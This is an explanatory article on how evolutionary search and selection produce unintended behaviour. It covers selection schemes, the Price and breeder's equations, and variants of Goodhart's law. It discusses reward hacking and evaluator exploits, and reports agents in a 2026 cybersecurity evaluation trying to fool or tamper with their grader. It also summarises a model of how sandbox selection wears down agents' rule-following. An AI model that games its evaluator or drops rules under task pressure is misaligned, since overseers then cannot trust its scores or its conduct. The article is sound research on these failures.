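# Evolutionary search for AI systems and the unintended behaviour that selection produces

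## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find good designs through repeated variation and selection. An algorithm keeps a population of candidates (such as programs, robot controllers, neural networks or antenna shapes), tests each one, copies those that test best, changes the copies slightly and repeats the process. The idea is about as old as the computer. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, cite a 1948 report by Alan Turing. Researchers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s under several names, including genetic algorithms and evolution strategies, and the branches merged in the 1990s. An evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

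People who run an evolutionary search set a test and get back something that passes it, which is not always what they had in mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally. This section starts with the mechanics of the search because they explain much of how selection produces behaviour that nobody scored or wanted.

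### Three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation), the differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in these differences (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes.

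The list does not include genes or life, and Lewontin noted that the inheritance could be cultural. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues supplied RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and raw materials, and found that faster-copying mutants took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. It doubled every 2.0 minutes with the chemical present, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original, although both doubled every minute without it.

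Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrects Lewontin's 1970 wording, which required fitness itself to be heritable. Only the trait has to pass from parent to child. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Godfrey-Smith also rejects some authors' requirement that variation be random. Selection can act on changes that are already biased towards improvement, although it then explains less of the outcome. This matters in practice now that engineers ask language models to write the changes.

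He is also inclined to say that culling alone is not evolution by natural selection. If a disease kills the weaker half of a population and nobody breeds, the mix of types has changed, but heredity has played no part. Independent sampling differs from evolutionary search for the same reason. It means asking a language model for a thousand fresh programs and keeping the best one, without deriving new programs from it.

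### One generation, step by step

Consider a hypothetical population of six controllers for a legged robot. Each controller is a list of numbers that sets how far and how fast each leg swings. The designer wants a steady walk and scores each controller by the distance the robot covers before it falls, an example Lehman and colleagues also use. This scoring rule is the fitness function. The evaluator is what applies the rule, in this case a physics simulator and the code that measures the distance.

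The fitness function and the evaluator can fail independently. Distance may be a poor measure of steadiness, which is a fault in the fitness function. The simulator may also have a bug that lets a foot push off against nothing, which is a fault in the evaluator even if the fitness function is sensible. A candidate that scores well without doing the intended task is called an evaluator exploit, also commonly known as reward hacking or specification gaming.

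The next step is to choose parents, which can be done by several rules. The table gives the expected number of copies of each controller among six children under three of these rules.

| Controller | Distance (m) | Truncation, best third | Tournaments of two | In proportion to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| B | 6.0 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 4.0 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| D | 3.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
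| E | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F | 1.0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Truncation is the crudest selection method. The thesis *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) defines it as sorting the population of *N* and giving each member of the best fraction *T* the same chance, 1/(*TN*), of becoming a parent, while the rest have no chance. With *N* = 6 and *T* = 1/3, the two best members, A and B, each have a chance of one half.

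In a tournament, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats until it has enough parents. The number drawn, called the tournament size, sets the strength of selection. In the table, the same candidate can come up twice in one draw, so F has a slim chance of winning, which happens when no other candidate is drawn. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournaments as the standard choice in the field because they are simple and efficient. Tournaments also use only the order of the scores, so adding 100 metres to every distance in the table would leave the tournament column unchanged. Under the proportional rule, the same change would lower A's expected copies from 1.88 to 1.03 and raise F's to 0.97, so selection would nearly stop.

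Suppose the algorithm used truncation and made three copies each of A and B. The mutation operator then introduces variation by changing one number in each copy. A's children walk 8.2, 7.1 and 0.4 metres, and B's walk 6.6, 6.0 and 5.1. The average has risen from 4.0 to about 5.6 and the best from 7.5 to 8.2, although one child is worse than anything in the first generation. Many algorithms also use recombination, which builds a child from two or more parents, for instance by combining A's front-leg settings with B's hind-leg settings. The six children replace their parents and the loop begins again.

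Evolutionary search can improve a design without anyone knowing why one candidate does better than another. It relies on a rule of thumb that Altenberg (2016) states in *Evolutionary Computation*: modifying the trials that came closest gives the best chance of further improvement. This works as long as similar candidates get similar scores. If tiny changes alter the score unpredictably, breeding from the best candidates has little advantage over guessing. Even when the method works, it is not guaranteed to find the best possible design, and Eiben and Smith prefer to call these algorithms "approximizers".

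Eiben and Smith also observe that the selection step uses only the scores, which matters a lot for unintended behaviour. Engineers can reuse the same machinery on a new problem once they have changed the fitness function and the way a list of numbers becomes a working candidate. But anything a controller does that doesn't affect its distance has no effect on selection, even if it is harmful.

In the example, the whole first generation disappeared after one round, including A, which had walked farther than five of the six children that replaced it. Designers often prevent such losses. One method is elitism, in which the algorithm carries its best few candidates over unchanged. Another is to keep an archive of past candidates, chosen for their score or for their difference from one another, so that the algorithm can draw parents from it many generations later. Archives are especially useful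 in novelty search, which scores a candidate by how much it differs from earlier ones.

Real runs vary widely in size. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes one in which John Long's team evolved the tails of swimming robots to test an idea about why early fish acquired backbones. The run used three physical robots and lasted ten generations, and the team made every new tail by hand from gelatine. Another run, on the evolution of cooperation, had a population of 1,000 in teams of ten and lasted 300 generations.

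### How fast a better variant takes over

Suppose that a share *x* of a large population has the better of two scores, that parents come from tournaments of two, and that there is no mutation. A child inherits the worse score only if both contestants had it, which happens with probability (1 − *x*)². So in the next generation the better variant has a share of

1 − (1 − *x*)².

If a variant starts at 1% of the population, its share grows to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.7%, 14.9%, 27.5%, 47.4%, 72.4% and 92.4% over eight generations, and reaches 99.4% in the ninth. An observer would see very little for most of that time, and then the variant would quickly spread to almost the whole population.

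Goldberg and Deb give the general form in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. With tournaments of size *s*, each generation raises the worse variant's share of the population to the power *s*. If the better variant starts with share *x*, the worse variant's share after *t* generations is (1 − *x*) to the power *s*^*t*. Three generations with tournaments of eight therefore have the same effect as nine generations with tournaments of two. The formula does not include the margin of victory, so a controller that reliably walks a millimetre farther spreads as fast as one that walks twice as far, whether the extra millimetre comes from a better gait or from a rounding error in the simulator.

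The usual measure is takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of rounds until a population that began with one copy of its best member consists entirely of copies of it. For tournaments of size *s* in a population of *n*, Goldberg and Deb estimate that all but one candidate will be copies of the best after roughly (ln *n* + ln ln *n*) / ln *s* generations. A large population therefore gives surprisingly little protection against takeover. With tournaments of two, it takes about 13 generations for a thousand candidates and about 24 for a million.

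Removing poor candidates can drive selection as well as copying good ones does, so someone who only throws out failures is still applying quite strong selection. Goldberg and Deb also analysed Genitor, an algorithm that adds one child at a time and removes whichever candidate is currently worst. Even if Genitor picks parents without using their scores, the best candidate's share at first grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the time it takes to replace a population's worth of candidates, compared with a factor of 2 for tournaments of two.

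The formula's main limit, as Goldberg and Deb make clear, is that it describes only how the best candidate already present spreads. The search must still produce good candidates, and if one variant takes over too quickly, the population loses the diversity from which something better might have come. Legg, Hutter and Kumar, in *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, explain that weak selection makes progress slow, while strong selection tends to leave the population stuck on a design that no small change improves. A winning candidate also spreads with all its components. Goldberg and Deb note that a component with little effect on the score can become universal because of an early, accidental association with components that matter.

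Chance is the other limit, because it can eliminate the best candidate. In a population of 100, a full round of 100 two-way tournaments has about a 13% chance of never drawing the single best candidate, which is then lost. Chance can also spread a trait through the whole population when that trait gives no advantage. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measured how long populations took to become uniform under different selection schemes when every candidate had the same fitness. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it works faster in small populations. So even if every surviving candidate shares a behaviour, selection may not have favoured it. To test whether it did, researchers can use a neutral control, which is a second run with copying and mutation but no selection.

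### Artificial and natural selection inside a computer

Everything described so far is artificial selection, in which a person writes down a criterion and the algorithm applies it, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses. Evolution in a computer can also run without a criterion. Lehman and colleagues describe systems in which digital organisms compete for processor time or for the memory into which they write their copies. Those that manage to copy themselves become common, and the rest disappear.

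In such a system, faster copying can be enough by itself for one type to outnumber another. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. The first type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the second by √2, about 1.41. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but if the two types start in equal numbers, the fast type outnumbers the slow one by 32 to 1 after ten days.

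The importance of the distinction between artificial and natural selection is debatable. Godfrey-Smith holds that it has no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice play a causal role in many cases that everyone calls natural, such as a peahen choosing a mate. The arithmetic of how a variant takes over a population is certainly the same in both. But the distinction matters for predicting what a search will produce. Artificial selection has a written criterion that can be inspected, even if it turns out to mean something other than its author thought. Natural selection has no such criterion, so one has to work out from the details of the environment what will copy itself well there.

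*Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) covers populations of physical units, such as robots on another planet, in which the environment determines which units survive, either alone or together with a task score set by a user. No central program runs the loop. Individuals control their own reproduction, which happens in different places. When a user sets a score, it is one of several selection pressures and not necessarily the strongest.

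### What "open-ended" means

Lehman and colleagues call evolution without a fitness function open-ended, but most people who study open-endedness require more. *TerraLingua* (2026), which presents a simulated world where language-model agents gather food, reproduce and leave texts behind for others, uses the term for a system that keeps producing new structures, retains and builds on earlier innovations, and does not settle into an equilibrium. A population of digital organisms can evolve without a fitness function and still not meet this definition. The same paper reports that older artificial-life systems often stalled.

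The definition is hard to apply. To measure novelty, a researcher must decide beforehand what to count, such as distinct gaits in walking robots, but an open-ended system is supposed to produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated. If the robots begin to build ramps, counting gaits will not capture this. Researchers also disagree about whether open-endedness and creativity are distinct or two aspects of the same thing, and about how to classify borderline systems. POET, for example, evolves training environments together with the agents trained in them, so the tasks keep getting harder. *TerraLingua* classes it with systems that optimise a fixed objective, because the measure remains success at the task.

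*TerraLingua* uses a language model to read the records afterwards and describe what emerged, without feeding anything back into the world. This avoids fixing every category in advance, but what counts as interesting then depends largely on the model and its instructions. Every experiment is also finite, so none can prove that novelty would have continued. It seems safest to call a search open-ended when its builders mean it to keep producing new and more complex results with no final target, and to treat whether it succeeds as a separate, empirical question.

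### Selection and gradient training

The neural networks behind today's language models are produced by gradient training instead. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient training adjusts the weights of a single network, so it needs no competing networks or offspring. The textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* credits much of deep learning's success to backpropagation, an algorithm that efficiently calculates a slope for every weight. The slope is the direction and rate at which the objective would change if that weight changed slightly. Training shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the objective, then repeats.

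Evolution needs much less information, because a tournament depends only on which candidate did better. For this reason, another chapter of the same book, *The Basics*, suggests evolutionary methods for problems where rewards are sparse and noisy and an estimate of the slope may be close to meaningless.

Evolutionary search and gradient training both optimise against a score, and if the score rewards the wrong thing, both push towards the wrong thing. But not everything that holds for one holds for the other. Takeover and drift happen to populations, and a single network in training is not a population. Side traits also spread differently. Selection copies a whole candidate, including its useless parts, whereas a gradient gives no push to a weight that has no effect on the objective. Gradient training has side effects of its own, because the same weights serve many behaviours, but they arise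 differently and there is no particular reason to expect them to be of the same kind or size.

A large mutation can land on a flaw in the evaluator that no slope leads to, so a model's good record under small gradient steps is little evidence of what a long evolutionary search would find with the same evaluator. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, lies in between, since it can also find such a flaw by chance. Some evolution strategies are themselves a kind of gradient method, because they use the scores of many mutants to estimate a slope for one model.

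Many current systems contain both processes. Agents like those in *TerraLingua* typically run on language models with frozen weights, so changes can accumulate over generations only in the texts and tools that the agents pass on. If such a population shows an odd habit, selection may have produced it, or the model may have had it from the start.

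## What theory says about traits that nobody selected for

Around 1970, while reworking W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, George Price found an equation that splits any change in a trait's average value in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to copying. The equation applies to any measurable trait, whether or not the fitness function includes it.

### The Price equation

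The equation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* · *d*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait and *w* is the number of children it leaves. A bar or an E marks an average over all the parents, including those that leave no children. Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from the parents to the children, and *d* is the average trait value of a parent's children minus the parent's own value. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more children.

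The six robot controllers walked between 1.0 and 7.5 metres, and truncation selection gave the best two, A and B, three children each. The average number of children is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. For distance, the covariance term is the mean of A and B minus the mean of all six, or 6.75 − 4.0 = 2.75 metres. A's children walked 2.27 metres less than A on average, and B's walked 0.10 metres less than B, so the second term is −1.18 metres. The two terms add up to 1.57 metres, which is the rise in mean distance from 4.0 to about 5.6 metres.

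Suppose the controllers also differ in how hard they make the robots' feet hit the floor, which nobody measures. On an arbitrary scale, A scores 9, B 7, C 4, D 5, E 3 and F 2, an average of 5. A and B average 8. If their offspring stamp as hard as they do, the average impact rises from 5 to 8 in one generation, although the fitness function has no term for impact. The covariance is the same whether stamping helps a robot walk farther or A and B just happen to do both.

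The second term measures how copying changes the trait. If a language model writes the mutations and tends to add a logging routine to every program it edits, logging will spread even though it has no effect on the score. A neutral control roughly isolates this term because, without selection, the covariance averages to zero over many runs. The estimate can still be off because the second term counts only parents that reproduce, and a language model may edit a polished program differently from a clumsy one.

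The Price equation needs almost no assumptions because it is an accounting identity, but for the same reason it predicts very little. Predicting a trait's average in the next generation requires knowing how the trait will pass from parent to child.

### Traits that move together

Plant and animal breeders use a simpler equation that does predict how much a trait's average will change. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives it as Δ*z̄* = *h*²*S*. The selection differential *S* is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The heritability *h*² is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on. In the robot example, *S* was 2.75 metres and the response Δ*z̄* was 1.57 metres, so the heritability in that generation was 0.57.

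Russell Lande extended this to several traits at once in 1979, and Lande and Stevan Arnold showed in 1983 how to measure selection on traits that are correlated with one another. The multivariate breeder's equation is

Δ***z̄*** = **G*β***

in which Δ***z̄*** is a list of the changes in each trait's average over one generation. The list ***β*** holds the selection gradients. Each gradient is the slope of relative fitness on one trait with the other traits held fixed, as Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines it. **G** is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of traits elsewhere.

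Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Relative fitness rises by 0.4 for each unit of the first trait and doesn't depend on the second.

- The first trait changes by 1 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × 0 = +0.4 per generation.
- The second changes by (−0.5) × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = −0.2 per generation.

The second trait is a simple example of a correlated trait. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits every response into a direct part from the diagonal of **G** and an indirect part from the off-diagonal entries. If the first trait were a program's speed and the second its readability, the programs would lose half a unit of readability for each unit of speed they gained. The designer could stop this loss by adding a gradient of 0.2 on readability, but speed would then rise by only 0.3 per generation, a quarter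 less than before.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the covariance. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, on wild red deer, makes the general point that **G** can deflect a population away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest. But in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, also on red deer, the deflection was tiny. Selection favoured earlier births and heavier calves, and the genetic correlation between birth date and birth weight was only −0.16, with an interval that included zero. The two-trait equation predicted that births would move 1.41 days earlier over the study period, while the one-trait equation predicted 1.45 days.

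The models reviewed in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* assume that many genes affect each trait and that the trait follows a normal distribution. A program's running time might roughly fit these assumptions, but a bug doesn't, because a program either has it or lacks it. **G** also changes as selection uses up variation, and in a search with strong selection one variant can take over in about ten generations. Multiplying the −0.2 by a hundred is therefore not a reliable way to predict the change over a hundred generations.

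Unlike a biologist studying deer, an engineer can estimate the covariance that a mutation operator creates between two traits by running the operator a thousand times on the same parent and measuring both traits in the children. The estimate holds only near that parent, but it takes little compute and can reveal a side effect before the run begins.

### Four ways for a score to mislead

The breeder's equation takes fitness as given. In an engineered search, fitness is a score that stands in for something the designer wants. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four versions, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

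In the regressional version of Goodhart's law, the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting the highest score partly selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

In the extremal version, the correlation holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Controllers that walk farther may generally be steadier, but the one that walks farthest may do so by stumbling headlong, which ordinary controllers never do. *Embedded Agency* notes that this version is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

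Causal Goodhart arises when the score and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that grades answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the grader may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its grades then makes them longer but no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires something that works against the measure. The same 2022 paper says it was not expected to appear, because the models involved were too weak. That expectation is now out of date. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) recount an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They add that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

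A simple evolved controller has no model of its evaluator, so if a mutation triggers a bug in the simulator, the result may look like cheating but better fits the extremal version of Goodhart's law. The adversarial version becomes plausible when the candidates are themselves capable agents, or when the mutation operator is a language model that can read the evaluator's code.

### How much of a high score is real

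The regressional case has an exact answer if one is willing to make some assumptions. Let a candidate's score be its true value plus an error. Let value and error be independent, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A candidate scores 4. Value and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their expected contributions must be equal, and together they make 4. The candidate's expected true value is therefore 2. With unequal variances, the expected value is

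score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

*Embedded Agency* describes this version as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to discount the scores. The discount corrects the designer's expectations but doesn't affect the search. Halving every score, for example, doesn't change the ranking, so the same candidates become parents.

Testing each candidate several times changes the ranking if the error is random. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error in each test also has variance 1. A candidate that averages 4 over four fresh tests then has an expected true value of 3.2. But a candidate that exploits a bug in the evaluator scores higher on every test, and its children inherit the exploit. Because random error isn't inherited, selection accumulates the kind of error that repeated testing can't remove.

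The breeder's equation gives some idea of how fast selection on a score raises true value and repeatable error. If the two are uncorrelated heritable traits and the score is their sum, both have the same selection gradient, so each rises in proportion to its own heritable variance. Early in a run, when candidates differ a great deal in true value, most of the gain in score may be real. Once the candidates are about equally good, most of the remaining heritable variance may be in the error.

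### Errors with heavy tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed. Higher scores still go with higher value, but value rises less than the score does. This relationship changes when huge errors are less rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. When two independent quantities with heavy tails have a large sum, the usual reason is that one of them is enormous. One of their models of optimisation accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to one round of truncation selection, and then raises the threshold. The outcome depends on the error:

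- If the error has a light enough tail (a normal distribution qualifies) and true value has no upper limit, the expected value of the accepted candidates grows without bound.
- If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of the unselected population.

A single bug can produce much the same pattern, even though a bonus of fixed size is not formally heavy-tailed. Suppose value and error are still normal, each with variance 1, but one candidate in 10,000 also triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score. Candidates that score above 4 have an average true value of 2.1, and about 4% of them have the bug. Raising the cutoff to 6 lowers the average true value to 0.3, because about 90% of the candidates above it have the bug. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives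 a similar, strong form of the law, in which score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains against a learned reward model and is penalised for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero and the outputs are no more useful than before.

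Then they looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. The rewards looked mostly normal, though one plot was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring gibberish found only modest rewards on extremely improbable sequences. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03. So these reward models seem fairly safe from the catastrophic version.

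That gives little reassurance about evolutionary search, where the score often comes from a simulator, a timer or a set of tests. The threshold results also assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without that assumption.

They note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe in their theorems. Exploits are still possible. Suppose the maximum score is 100%, and one candidate program in a million earns it by solving the problem, while one in 10,000 earns it by fooling the tests. About 99% of the perfect scores are then fake.

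### Why large searches find rare exploits

If each candidate has a chance *p* of being an exploit, and the candidates are independent, *n* draws contain at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 8,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.9999^8,000, or about 55%. That chance is about 1% for 100 draws and 95% for 30,000.

An engineer who reads a hundred candidates and finds nothing wrong has learned little about what a run of 8,000 will contain. If 1 candidate in 10,000 has a fault, 99 in 100 such inspections would find nothing. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 candidates with no faults.

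The formula is only a guide, because successive candidates in an evolutionary search are related. A search that spends all 8,000 candidates on variations of one design may never get near the exploit. But evolutionary search can also be much more likely to find an exploit than the formula predicts. For example, an exploit might need two changes, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Independent sampling has to produce both at once, which has a chance of 1 in 100 million, so 8,000 draws have less than a 0.01% chance of finding the exploit. If the first change alone raises the score slightly, selection can spread it through the population, and each new candidate that inherits it then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining the second.

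If a new exploit survives its first generation in an evolutionary search, it can take over the population like any other high-scoring variant. In independent sampling, the exploit remains one candidate in 8,000, although anyone who keeps only the top-scoring candidate will pick it.

### When the rewarded behaviour keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the same behaviour wins in every generation. Brennan and colleagues study what happens when the winning behaviour varies. They imagine a lineage of copies of one agent, in which all the copies in a generation face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, the choice might be whether to send a document or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Every copy that took that action leaves *m* copies, and the others leave none.

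Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A copy that always does the task has the best individual odds, but a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

If a share *f* of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a task generation and *m*(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

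log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*)

The slope of this expression, 0.8/*f* − 0.2/(1 − *f*), is zero at *f* = 0.8, so the lineage does best when it matches the frequencies of reward. The table shows five typical generations, four that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, with *m* = 2.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a single copy succeeds | Size of the lineage after five generations (start = 1) |
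|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

In most generations, the copies that obey the rule look like a defect that selection should remove. They persist because lineages without them have died out. The same arithmetic underlies Kelly betting, in which a gambler divides money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

Brennan and colleagues call the growth that a lineage gives up its growth regret. With *p* as the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, it equals

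*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is again a KL divergence, this time between how often the environment rewards each action and how often the lineage takes it. The 95% lineage has a regret of 0.14 nats (natural-log units) per generation, so it ends up half the size of the best one after five generations. If the environment never rewards the task in some situation, *p* is zero and so is the best *f*, which makes an absolute rule against doing the task a special case of a tradeoff.

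The 80/20 result is correct for the model but quite sensitive to two of its assumptions. The first is that all copies face the same judgment in each generation. If that happens in only half of the generations, and the copies are judged independently in the rest, the best proportion of copies doing the task rises to 88%. If it happens in a tenth, the best proportion is 97%, and if it never happens, every copy should do the task. The second assumption is that a copy that fails leaves no offspring. If a copy that breaks the rule in a conduct generation keeps a tenth of its usual offspring, the best proportion is 89%. If it keeps a fifth, the lineage does best by always breaking the rule, even though a copy that does so in a conduct generation still loses 80% of its offspring.

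An ordinary evolutionary search with a fixed evaluator has no such uncertainty, so this argument gives no reason to expect hedging there. A search that scores every candidate in a generation on the same random subset of tests comes closer to having it. But an archive weakens the effect, because the search can bring back a type that failed an earlier generation's tests.

### Three ways to settle a conflict

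The model compares three policies for an agent that has a task to do and a rule to follow. The task-only policy always does the task. A sandbox here is a test environment with an automated scorer that checks only for completion. Selection in the sandbox favours the task-only policy over all others, whatever objectives the designers built into the agent, because selection acts on what the agent does. The lineage dies out in the first generation where selection rewards conduct, so a good record in the sandbox is weak evidence that a lineage will survive outside it.

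The fixed-weight policy gives each objective a constant weight. It does the task with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*θ*_C *u*_C − *θ*_T *u*_T))

where *u*_T is the value of completing the task, *u*_C is the importance of the rule, and the two *θ*s are the weights. Unless *θ*_T is zero, a large enough *u*_T pushes the probability towards one. An agent of this kind will eventually share a document that it should never share, if the request is urgent enough. With *θ*_T at zero nobody can buy the agent off in this way, but it then does the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

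The learned policy counts. If a situation has come up *n* times and the environment rewarded the task in *k* of them, the policy does the task with probability

(*α* + *k*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*)

The constants *α* and *β* express the starting assumption and work like a few imaginary past observations. The formula includes how often people have rewarded the task, but not the task's value.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations, in 60 of which people never reward the task. The best fixed weights had a regret of 0.074 nats per generation, compared with 0.005 for the learned policy after 20,000 generations. But the learned policy took about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed weights, and at the end it still broke the rule more often than the fixed weights did in 20 of the 60 forbidden situations. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned policy, because it can fit any pattern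 and the fixed weights can fit only one family of curves. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover every agent with a single combined score.

This can happen without any individual learning. Consider a population of many lineages, each with its own fixed share *f*, in which selection changes the size of each lineage. If the initial shares follow a beta distribution (the family of curves that *α* and *β* describe), the population's average behaviour follows the counting formula exactly, though this exact match again depends on all-or-nothing reproduction. A population can thus acquire a disposition from its history that no designer wrote and no individual member acquired. But selection can only change how common the existing shares are.

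### How later training wears down what an agent has learned

When people supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the learning socialization. They then ask what happens if a socialized agent goes back into a sandbox. Consider a situation in which people never reward the task. The agent has met it *N* times among people and then meets it *n* times in the sandbox, which rewards the task every time. The learned policy now breaks the rule with probability

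(*α* + *n*) / (*α* + *β* + *N* + *n*)

With *α* = *β*, it takes *N* sandbox exposures to bring this to one half, so doubling the good experience doubles the time it takes to undo. The first violation comes much sooner. If someone checks one decision per exposure, a violation becomes more likely than not after roughly √(2*N* ln 2) exposures, which is 12 for *N* = 100 and 37 for *N* = 1,000. Running many instances at once shortens the wait further, by a factor of the square root of their number when *N* is large.

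All this protection comes from memory. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome gradually forgets earlier ones. It flips within seven sandbox exposures, no matter how much good experience came before.

To see if anything similar happens without explicit counting, Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, in the same 144 situations. One kind learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Some of these trained only on the newest observation, while others replayed their whole history. The table compares them with the theory. In each pair, the first number is how many sandbox exposures it took before the network broke the rule half the time, and the second is the median wait for a first violation.

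| Earlier exposures among people | Theory | Network with full replay | Network without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 / 5 | 15 / 6 | 1 / 2 |
| 139 | 139 / 14 | 129 / 16 | 1 / 2 |
| 1,389 | 1,389 / 44 | 1,197 / 48 | 1 / 2 |

The second kind of network learned through REINFORCE, a standard method that strengthens whichever actions earned a reward. These networks settled on the more often rewarded action in each situation rather than hedging. That policy is best for a single copy but would doom a lineage in the model, where its regret is infinite. It was also the most reliable policy for keeping the rule. With full replay, the networks kept obeying the rule almost without exception through 3,000 sandbox generations, presumably because their history still contained far more human examples than sandbox ones.

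Memory didn't determine how the networks behaved in unfamiliar cases. When the value of the task was twice the highest level in training, the prediction networks broke the rule 8% or 9% of the time on average. Another network, which received an extra input marking the forbidden region, broke the rule 43% of the time, with results from 13% to 96% across five training runs. Five runs are too few to explain this, but the experiment shows that labelling a constraint does not necessarily make a network follow it.

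These results are weak evidence about language models, because the networks have two or three inputs and two possible actions, and developers don't normally replay a language model's entire training history at every update. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on an open-weight language model but have not run it.

### Learning a rule or building it in

A designer can avoid erosion by making the forbidden action unavailable. In the model, such a prohibition is the extreme case of a strong starting assumption. As *β* grows, experience changes the agent less, and when *β* is infinite, experience has no effect.

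Suppose first that the designer is right and people never reward the action. Over 139 exposures, a learner with no particular starting assumption commits 4.5 violations on average. A learner with *β* = 10,000 averages 0.014, and a learner with a prohibition commits none. If one violation shuts down a whole deployment, the learner with no particular starting assumption has a 0.7% chance of avoiding a shutdown, and only the learner with the prohibition is certain to avoid one.

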